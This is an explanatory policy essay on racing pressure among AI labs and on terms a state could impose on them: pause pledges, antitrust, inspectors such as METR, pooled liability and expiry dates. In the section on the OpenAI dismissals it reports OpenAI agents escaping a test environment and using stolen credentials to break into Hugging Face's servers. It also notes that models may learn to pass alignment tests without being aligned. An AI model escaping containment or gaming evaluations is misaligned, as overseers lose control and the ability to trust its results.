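The US government has given the labs very little protection in writing. They have no federal loan guarantee, no general shield from lawsuits or state laws, and no promise that the government will keep buying from them. Their obligations are also limited. A lab with a defence contract has to deliver what the contract specifies, but it has no general federal duty to submit a new model for testing before release.

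Monitoring is the weakest part of these bargains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on labs volunteering their models, and the government's stake in Intel did not even include a right to information. No one outside the government has been able to check how the Pentagon used Claude, although the dispute centred on two limits on that use.

In practice, the Pentagon and Anthropic could end their relationship, since the Pentagon had other suppliers and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them. But they had not agreed that either could leave without penalty.

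## Whether protecting labs from competition would make them safer

The American labs still compete with one another, and many people who worry about dangerous AI think this makes them careless. A lab that spends three more months on tests may lose customers to one that does not. A state could remove some of this pressure by giving one lab a monopoly, merging several, or letting them agree to slow down. This safety argument for an AI champion is better than the economic ones, and a mathematical model supports it.

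### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random ability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its level of care, wins. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

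A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward competitors. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters in the race. When µ is large, ability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

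Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same level of care, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its care by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But its AI is more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop reducing care when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(e × n). If µ/(e × n) exceeds 1, they take full precautions.

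With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a care level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. The table also shows results for less hostile and better informed teams, all with µ = 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
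| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a competitor is close will cut its precautions. When every team's ability is public, the leader's level of care equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a care level of 0.3 at full hostility (e = 1) and 0.6 at half (e = 0.5).

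In every case in the table, adding teams raises the risk, but this does not always hold. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

### What the model assumes

The formulas apply only to two or more teams. A lone team would take full precautions, because in this model the only reason to skimp on safety is to beat a rival. A monopolist's carefulness is therefore an assumption of the model, so the model can't be used as evidence that a monopolist would be careful. Rockwell had no competitor inside Rocky Flats and still neglected safety, because its fees depended largely on output.

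Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the first AI matters and that precautions always slow a team down. Real labs release new models every few months, customers can leave after an accident, and some precautions make a product easier to sell. The first assumption would be more realistic if AI could rapidly improve itself, because a small lead might then become permanent.

Even within the model, a state can lower the risk without reducing the number of teams. When nobody knows anyone's ability, the risk depends on hostility multiplied by the number of teams (e × n), so five teams with a hostility of 0.2 are as safe as two with 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering hostility by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also mention agreements to take more care than each team would choose alone. Such agreements would need inspectors, but the warning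 about information need not apply to inspections, because it concerns what teams know about one another's ability, not their precautions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model gained certain dangerous abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

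Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to the logic of the racing model, in which a team that is more careful than the others mostly makes a less careful team more likely to win. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

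In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on three other problems:

- Its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out.
- The federal government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.
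- One company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

A monopoly would have given Anthropic more time for the laboratory studies, but would not have changed the political climate or enabled the company to stop a hostile state's hackers.

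The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises non-binding public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Their complaint is fair, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the promise on paper by making the later safeguards easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the promise's purpose.

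Competition had also helped to spread the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. By his account, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible, and a monopoly would remove it because staff would have no other lab to join.

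On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows people's intentions and values. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. A lab can therefore slow down somewhat on its own, at least when it is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. In the model, a leader can take more care than a team that is level with its competitors.

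The announcement also shows how little Anthropic was willing to do alone. Amodei wants every lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

### Permission to slow down together

The AI Daily Brief reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement that competitive pressure prevents any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, but conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.

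Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to pause development together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause similar models until those models met set safety thresholds. If a court considered a joint pause to be a restriction of output, the pause would be illegal per se, according to Lawfare, so its benefits would be no defence. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves to such a scheme. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

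Labs that agree to slow development risk being sued. In September a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of making such an agreement illegally and possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

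A joint slowdown protects the leading labs if its limits also stop newcomers from reaching the frontier. The leaders then keep their position and save money, even if the concern about safety is sincere. If only the leaders slow down, smaller competitors can catch up.

### One Western project

A government could go further and combine the labs. The research group Forethought considers this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain the labs if they stayed separate. Its best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power,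 but Forethought stresses how uncertain this is.

A single project would be closer to the government than any one of several labs, and would have less reason to sell its best models to everybody else. Outsiders would also lose the criticism of competing labs, which examine one another's models and have the skill and motive to expose bad practice. If somebody secretly trained the only advanced model to serve a small group, few people outside the project could detect it. Forethought notes that a government could write checks and balances into the project, but they would be easier to abandon than competition, since the project could survive without them.

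Being able to compare firms also matters for safety. Tohoku Electric built its Onagawa nuclear plant on higher ground than TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which made TEPCO's choices look avoidable. A country with only one AI project would have no other domestic project to compare it with.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but Washington leads. Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for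 delays and overspending.

The case for the allied project is that its clear lead would reduce the pressure to rush, and that partners would expect evidence before risky decisions. But Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions and mostly notify or consult allies and companies. Their main power would be to withdraw, and that power would weaken once they had spent their money and handed over their staff.

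Some of the people most afraid of AI reject a national monopoly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risks of loss of control, war and authoritarian rule as high under a US national project, and only the risk of misuse by others as low. They rate the risk of loss of control as equally high with today's competing companies, because the race continues under both arrangements. They favour an international halt.

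### Stolen models and the race with China

Security is probably the best practical reason to combine labs, because a thief who copies a model's weights can ignore its developer's precautions. RAND has defined five levels of protection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and that stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. The fourth and fifth levels can require intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. If only one lab adopted these measures, it would work more slowly and lose staff to its competitors.

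Competition does discourage security here, but the government could require the same security of every lab and help them achieve it without creating a monopoly. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to guard than several small ones. Secrecy also has dangers. Belfield points out that it contributed to American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Cold War, because few people could check the claims.

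Combining Western labs would leave their Chinese competitors in place. If the United States were nine months ahead, it could spend up to nine months on safety before China caught up. Pooling the labs' chips might add three months, but China could cancel that gain by pooling its own. If China stole the weights, the whole lead would vanish. Forethought also expects that pausing would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. It thinks centralising would probably intensify the race, though this could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond.

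Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the related idea that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri says it makes three false promises:

- A lasting lead: the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.
- Faster innovation: clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- More security: the same race spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and pushes each country to deploy systems it cannot control.

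The argument about innovation is the weakest, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. The figures on the lead are stronger evidence against racing, but they also support the case for racing, because a country that slows down alone may soon lose its lead if a competitor is only months behind. Abiri answers that being first is worth little if others can copy the technology and nobody can control it. That is persuasive for dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered disease, but less so for a military advantage that a country could use within those few months.

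Abiri argues against deregulation, so the argument does not rule out a strictly regulated monopoly. But it does count against a state shielding its champion from both competitors and safety rules in the name of beating China.

### When a protected lab would take care

Suppose a lab has no competitors. Full precautions for its next model cost $2 billion, and skipping them adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If a disaster would cost the lab $100 billion, skipping the precautions has an expected cost of $5 billion, so they are worth paying for. If bankruptcy or a cap on liability limits the lab's loss to $20 billion, the expected cost is only $1 billion, and the lab saves money by skipping them. The lab would also skip them if it would bear the full $100 billion but its managers believed the added risk was only 1 percentage point. TEPCO's managers may have underestimated the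 risk of tsunamis in this way.

Removing competitors makes a lab safer only if competition was its main reason for skimping on safety, and if it would still lose enough from an accident to want to prevent one. Removing only some competitors may not be enough, since Boeing rushed the 737 MAX when Airbus was its only serious competitor.

Somebody also has to check that the lab spends the time it gains on safety. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each lab with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could compare how different labs handle the same fault, but if there were only one lab, the government would need its own engineers who know the work well enough to judge it, as Naval Reactors has. These engineers would also need the power to stop a training run, which a government would be reluctant to use against its only lab.

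## Which terms of earlier bargains could bind AI developers

Engineers with the power to stop a training run are only one of the things a state could ask of a lab in return for its favour. Earlier bargains also used shareholdings, shared patents, pooled insurance, second suppliers and expiry dates. Labs differ from the firms that accepted those terms in several ways:

- Several labs compete at the frontier, whereas AT&T and Anglo-Persian had little or no competition at home.
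- Their money is mostly private and their customers are all over the world. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts and stayed in business.
- A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product.
- A model loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, add that Chinese and open-source competitors are only a few months behind and give similar models away.
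- Researchers can move to a competitor within weeks and take much of what they know with them.
- Governments know less about the technology than the labs do. The Navy understood reactors at least as well as its contractors.
- A lab can change its product after selling it. Most customers use a model that runs in a data centre, so it may behave differently tomorrow although nobody has delivered anything new.

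A government that is one customer among millions can't rely on its purchases to control a lab's conduct, so it needs legal powers. What it learns about a model also goes out of date quickly.

### State shares and golden shares

Britain's majority holding in Anglo-Persian gave it little control, because ministers would not use their veto and had come to depend on the income. For shares in an AI lab to give a government more control, they would need to carry rights that it was prepared to use, and bring in too little money to influence the officials who regulate the company. The 5 percent of OpenAI under discussion meets neither condition, because it could be worth tens of billions of dollars and nobody has published any rights that would come with it.

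R Street, an American free-market think tank, opposes even small government stakes in companies, arguing that governments use them to put politics ahead of commercial judgement. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. The larger stake let it defeat a board proposal to give every share one vote, which would have ended the state's double voting rights. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

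These cases are a fair warning, but R Street overstates the case by calling the record consistent. Britain owned far more of Anglo-Persian than France did of Renault and interfered far less. R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's shareholding in Deutsche Telekom, which lobbied to protect its old copper network. But AT&T held back its own answering machine without any state shareholder, so the protected market may have mattered more than the shares. Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing, even though its government owners argued over which country should lose jobs after the A380 ran two years late.

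R Street's best argument, which is specific to AI, is that people use a model's answers to form opinions, so a government with influence over a lab could press it to change what the model tells them about politics. A law that limited a golden share to a short list of decisions, such as a foreign takeover or the transfer of weights abroad, would reduce this danger. The British Treasury wrote such a list in 1914 but refused to make it binding. Even a well-drafted veto could only block decisions, so it could not make a lab run a test, and a government director who did not understand the model would not know when to use the veto.

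A government can also gain control without buying anything. It can restrict a lab's customers, vet its staff, impose security rules and ration its computing power, adding measures as officials become more worried. This process, sometimes called soft nationalisation, seems more likely than an outright takeover, since the industry is enormous and a lab such as Google DeepMind would be hard to separate from its parent. Those obstacles would matter less if officials came to see AI as a threat to the state. The problem with gradual control is that each measure adds an obligation without any agreement on what the lab gets in return or how the arrangement ends.

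### Inspectors inside the labs

Inspection worked on the Navy's reactors, where the inspectors understood the work and could stop it. At Rocky Flats, inspectors found the faults but other officials set the contractor's fee, and inspection failed.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially.

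The first such team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

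Earlier terms were much weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or blocked it, but it asked for minor changes and redacted nothing.

### What METR found and could not publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on the study full-time between 12 August and 29 October. METR's staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

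METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, or 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

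Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers.

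A lab can have a serious reason to redact evidence. If it has learned how to double its pace, a full description would help every competitor, including those in China, and might intensify the race that frightens Anthropic's staff. But a company that can redact evidence could also remove material that merely embarrassed it, and readers would not know. METR had the right to reveal that its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, which at least tells readers how far they are relying on METR's judgement.

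Access did expose one important difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to twofold Anthropic thought the speedup might be.

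The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Whether a guest can be an inspector

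Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with bank supervision is misleading because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

The November assessment supports part of this criticism. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the assessment. A bank could not cancel a supervisor's inquiry like this. One member of METR's team had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and declined its offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.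 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's conduct has been better than these ties would suggest. It took no payment for the assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026) had already said publicly that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it was too small and badly framed. A captured inspector would be very unlikely to publish such criticism. The small scale of the assessment is a harder problem. Eleven weeks at that staffing level is about half a year of one person's work, while Naval Reactors kept around 70 of its own people at each of its two laboratories.

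Inspectors of AI developers would also have fewer standards to apply than inspectors of a nuclear plant. GAO's auditors at Knolls could measure asbestos in the air and compare workers' radiation doses with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore worries about talk of auditing before there are standards to audit against, and wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that standards can develop.

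This is the best objection to relying on inspectors alone, but a weaker one to letting them in, because people who see how models are trained will probably be the first to work out what to measure. Inspectors can already easily verify whether a lab met some duties, such as waiting the promised number of days or investigating an incident it knew about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with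 an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It gave no details of the violations. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

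Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Without the messages or the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was right. The researchers' letter also said the company's handling of the affair had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear would do damage even if the dismissals were justified, because employees will say less to evaluators if they don't know which conversation might get them fired. Japanese nuclear workers had the same reason to stay silent after officials gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO.

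A law could turn METR's permission into a right by giving accredited inspectors access that a lab cannot cancel. It could also let employees answer inspectors' questions without breaching a confidentiality agreement. Inspectors could show disputed redactions to officials with security clearances, who would decide what to publish. Congress could act sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz (2026) passes on in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A committee could then read the redacted evidence in private and question the company about it.

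A public agency should have the power to stop a lab's work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, because an evaluator that a lab has invited in could hardly close the lab. But a government that tried to punish Anthropic over a contract might also misuse such an agency. A lab would have some defence if the agency had to publish its reasons for every order and the lab could appeal quickly to a court.

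### Compulsory sharing of methods

The 1956 decree against AT&T spread invention because AT&T's patents described things that outsiders could build and sell. The wartime decree against Standard Oil was less useful because the company could not hand over German know-how it had never received. AI labs are closer to the Standard Oil case, since much of their advantage lies in unpublished code, experience and weights. Making their patents free to use would transfer little of that advantage.

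An order to share the rest would transfer a great deal, some of it to people who should not have it. Every additional holder of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Sharing training methods could also bring more companies to the frontier and speed up those already there. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the redactions. Courts do impose such remedies on technology companies. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google, which owns a frontier lab, to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. But that order was meant to increase competition, which a safety regulator does not always want.

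Safety methods and reports of failures are better candidates for sharing. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to pass on such lessons. A lab whose agents broke out of a test environment could be required to tell its competitors within a few days how it happened, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Some of this already happens voluntarily. ABC News describes Balesni as working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI.

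Safety methods can also have commercial value. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab would have reason to call it a trade secret. A regulator would need experts to tell safety methods from commercial ones, and would probably do better to begin with incident reports, where the case for secrecy is weaker.

### Capped liability and pooled insurance

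In return for a limit on what they could owe, American nuclear operators accepted joint responsibility for one another's accidents. This gave them a reason to inspect each other, and each also risked losing its own reactor.

Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a version for AI. Developers would have to pay for catastrophic accidents whether or not they were negligent, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it. Trout expects insurers to study the risk, monitor developers and press for stricter rules.

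Suppose five labs each carried $1 billion of insurance and shared any further damage equally, up to $4 billion each. This arrangement would cover up to $21 billion for an accident. If an accident caused $11 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $1 billion and each lab would pay $2 billion. The owners of 95 reactors would split the same $10 billion excess into shares of about $105 million a reactor. Each lab would therefore have a much stronger reason to watch the others than a nuclear operator has.

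Power companies mostly serve different regions, so they lose little by showing each other how they run a plant. AI labs compete for the same customers with methods they keep secret, so they would not want one another's engineers inspecting them. Independent inspectors would have to do it instead. It may also be hard to prove which model helped a criminal, while it is clear which reactor has melted down.

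The main objection to the cap is that no lab in this example would pay more than $4 billion towards the damage, while the damage from an AI accident has no natural upper limit. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become much larger ones. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. That would encourage caution more than a low cap would, though a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. A government would also get little in return for giving the labs such valuable protection, because they have grown very large without it, whereas nuclear companies would not build anything until they had a cap.

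### Second suppliers and public labs

The wartime aluminium smelters and NASA's contracts with SpaceX created alternatives to a monopolist before officials had to decide whether they could do without it. With AI, the alternatives already exist. The Pentagon had agreements with four labs when it fell out with Anthropic, and Schneier and Sanders consider the best models so similar that they are close to commodities. A government can cheaply keep its alternatives open by writing software that works with several models and testing more than one, although having several suppliers does not make any of them careful.

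Schneier and Sanders argue that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money, the government should take the companies over and divide each in two. Research would go to a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centres would operate like a public water or electricity utility. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Public owners could choose to train only on properly licensed data, refuse advertising and avoid duplicating one another's enormous training runs.

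If, as the plan assumes, free models are only months behind and almost as good, the government could use those instead of rescuing two failed companies. Schneier and Sanders answer that the companies' people are valuable, but they also want to bring salaries into line with the civil service and accept that some employees would leave. The public might end up owning the companies' buildings but losing many of their best researchers to Google. Public ownership also doesn't ensure good oversight, since the government owned Rocky Flats and still oversaw it poorly.

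A smaller public programme seems more useful. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) argued that the government should build some AI of its own to reduce its dependence on contractors. Even a public lab well behind the frontier would train officials who could judge what companies tell them. Naval Reactors had that expertise, but DOE's managers at Rocky Flats did not. Public computing capacity would also let evaluators run expensive tests without asking the company being tested for free access to its models. The objection is cost, because chips age quickly and a government that pays engineers much less than the labs do will struggle to keep them.

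### Expiry dates

Fixed twenty-year charters made Parliament examine the East India Company's conduct, whereas earlier, irregular renegotiations mostly served to raise money. An expiry date therefore works best when both sides know it in advance and someone publishes evidence before the decision on whether to renew.

A twenty-year agreement would be far too long for AI. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, even a five-year agreement would cover as much progress as ten years at the earlier rate. Buchanan and Collins propose no end date for the labs' privileges under their grand bargain.

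Short terms would create a problem for investors. A company that builds a power station for its data centre needs to know that its permit will still be valid after the next model is released. A president who could reopen the whole bargain every year could also use each review to demand favours. The terms should therefore differ by protection. Permits and grid connections could run for decades, since they depend little on what a model can do. An antitrust exemption or a limit on liability could end after two years unless Congress renewed it, with the inspectors' findings published some months before the vote. The review could happen sooner if a model crossed an agreed capability threshold.

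An exemption that expires by default would also put the burden on the companies to show what the public had received, whereas critics of a permanent exemption would have to persuade Congress to take it away from some of the richest companies in the country. The companies would still lobby hard for renewal, and Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for decades while abuses in India continued.

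### The six terms compared

| Term | Condition it needs | Whether labs meet it now |
|---|---|---|
| State shares or a golden share | Narrow legal rights that the state will use, and little income from the company | No. OpenAI's proposed stake is large, with no published rights |
| Inspectors with legal access | Expertise, entry that the firm cannot revoke, an agency able to stop work, and protection for staff who talk | Partly. Skilled evaluators have access, but only by permission |
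| Compulsory sharing | Knowledge that others can use without helping thieves or speeding up the race | Yes for most incident reports, partly for safety methods, no for weights and training methods |
| Capped liability with pooled insurance | Firms that still lose heavily from an accident and can monitor one another | Mostly not. They are direct competitors, and damage could far exceed any cap |
| Second supplier or public computing capacity | Alternatives that exist before the state needs them | Yes for supply. Evaluators still rely on the labs for access to models |
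| Expiry date | A known date, published evidence and a legislature willing to refuse renewal | Not yet. The main proposals set no date |
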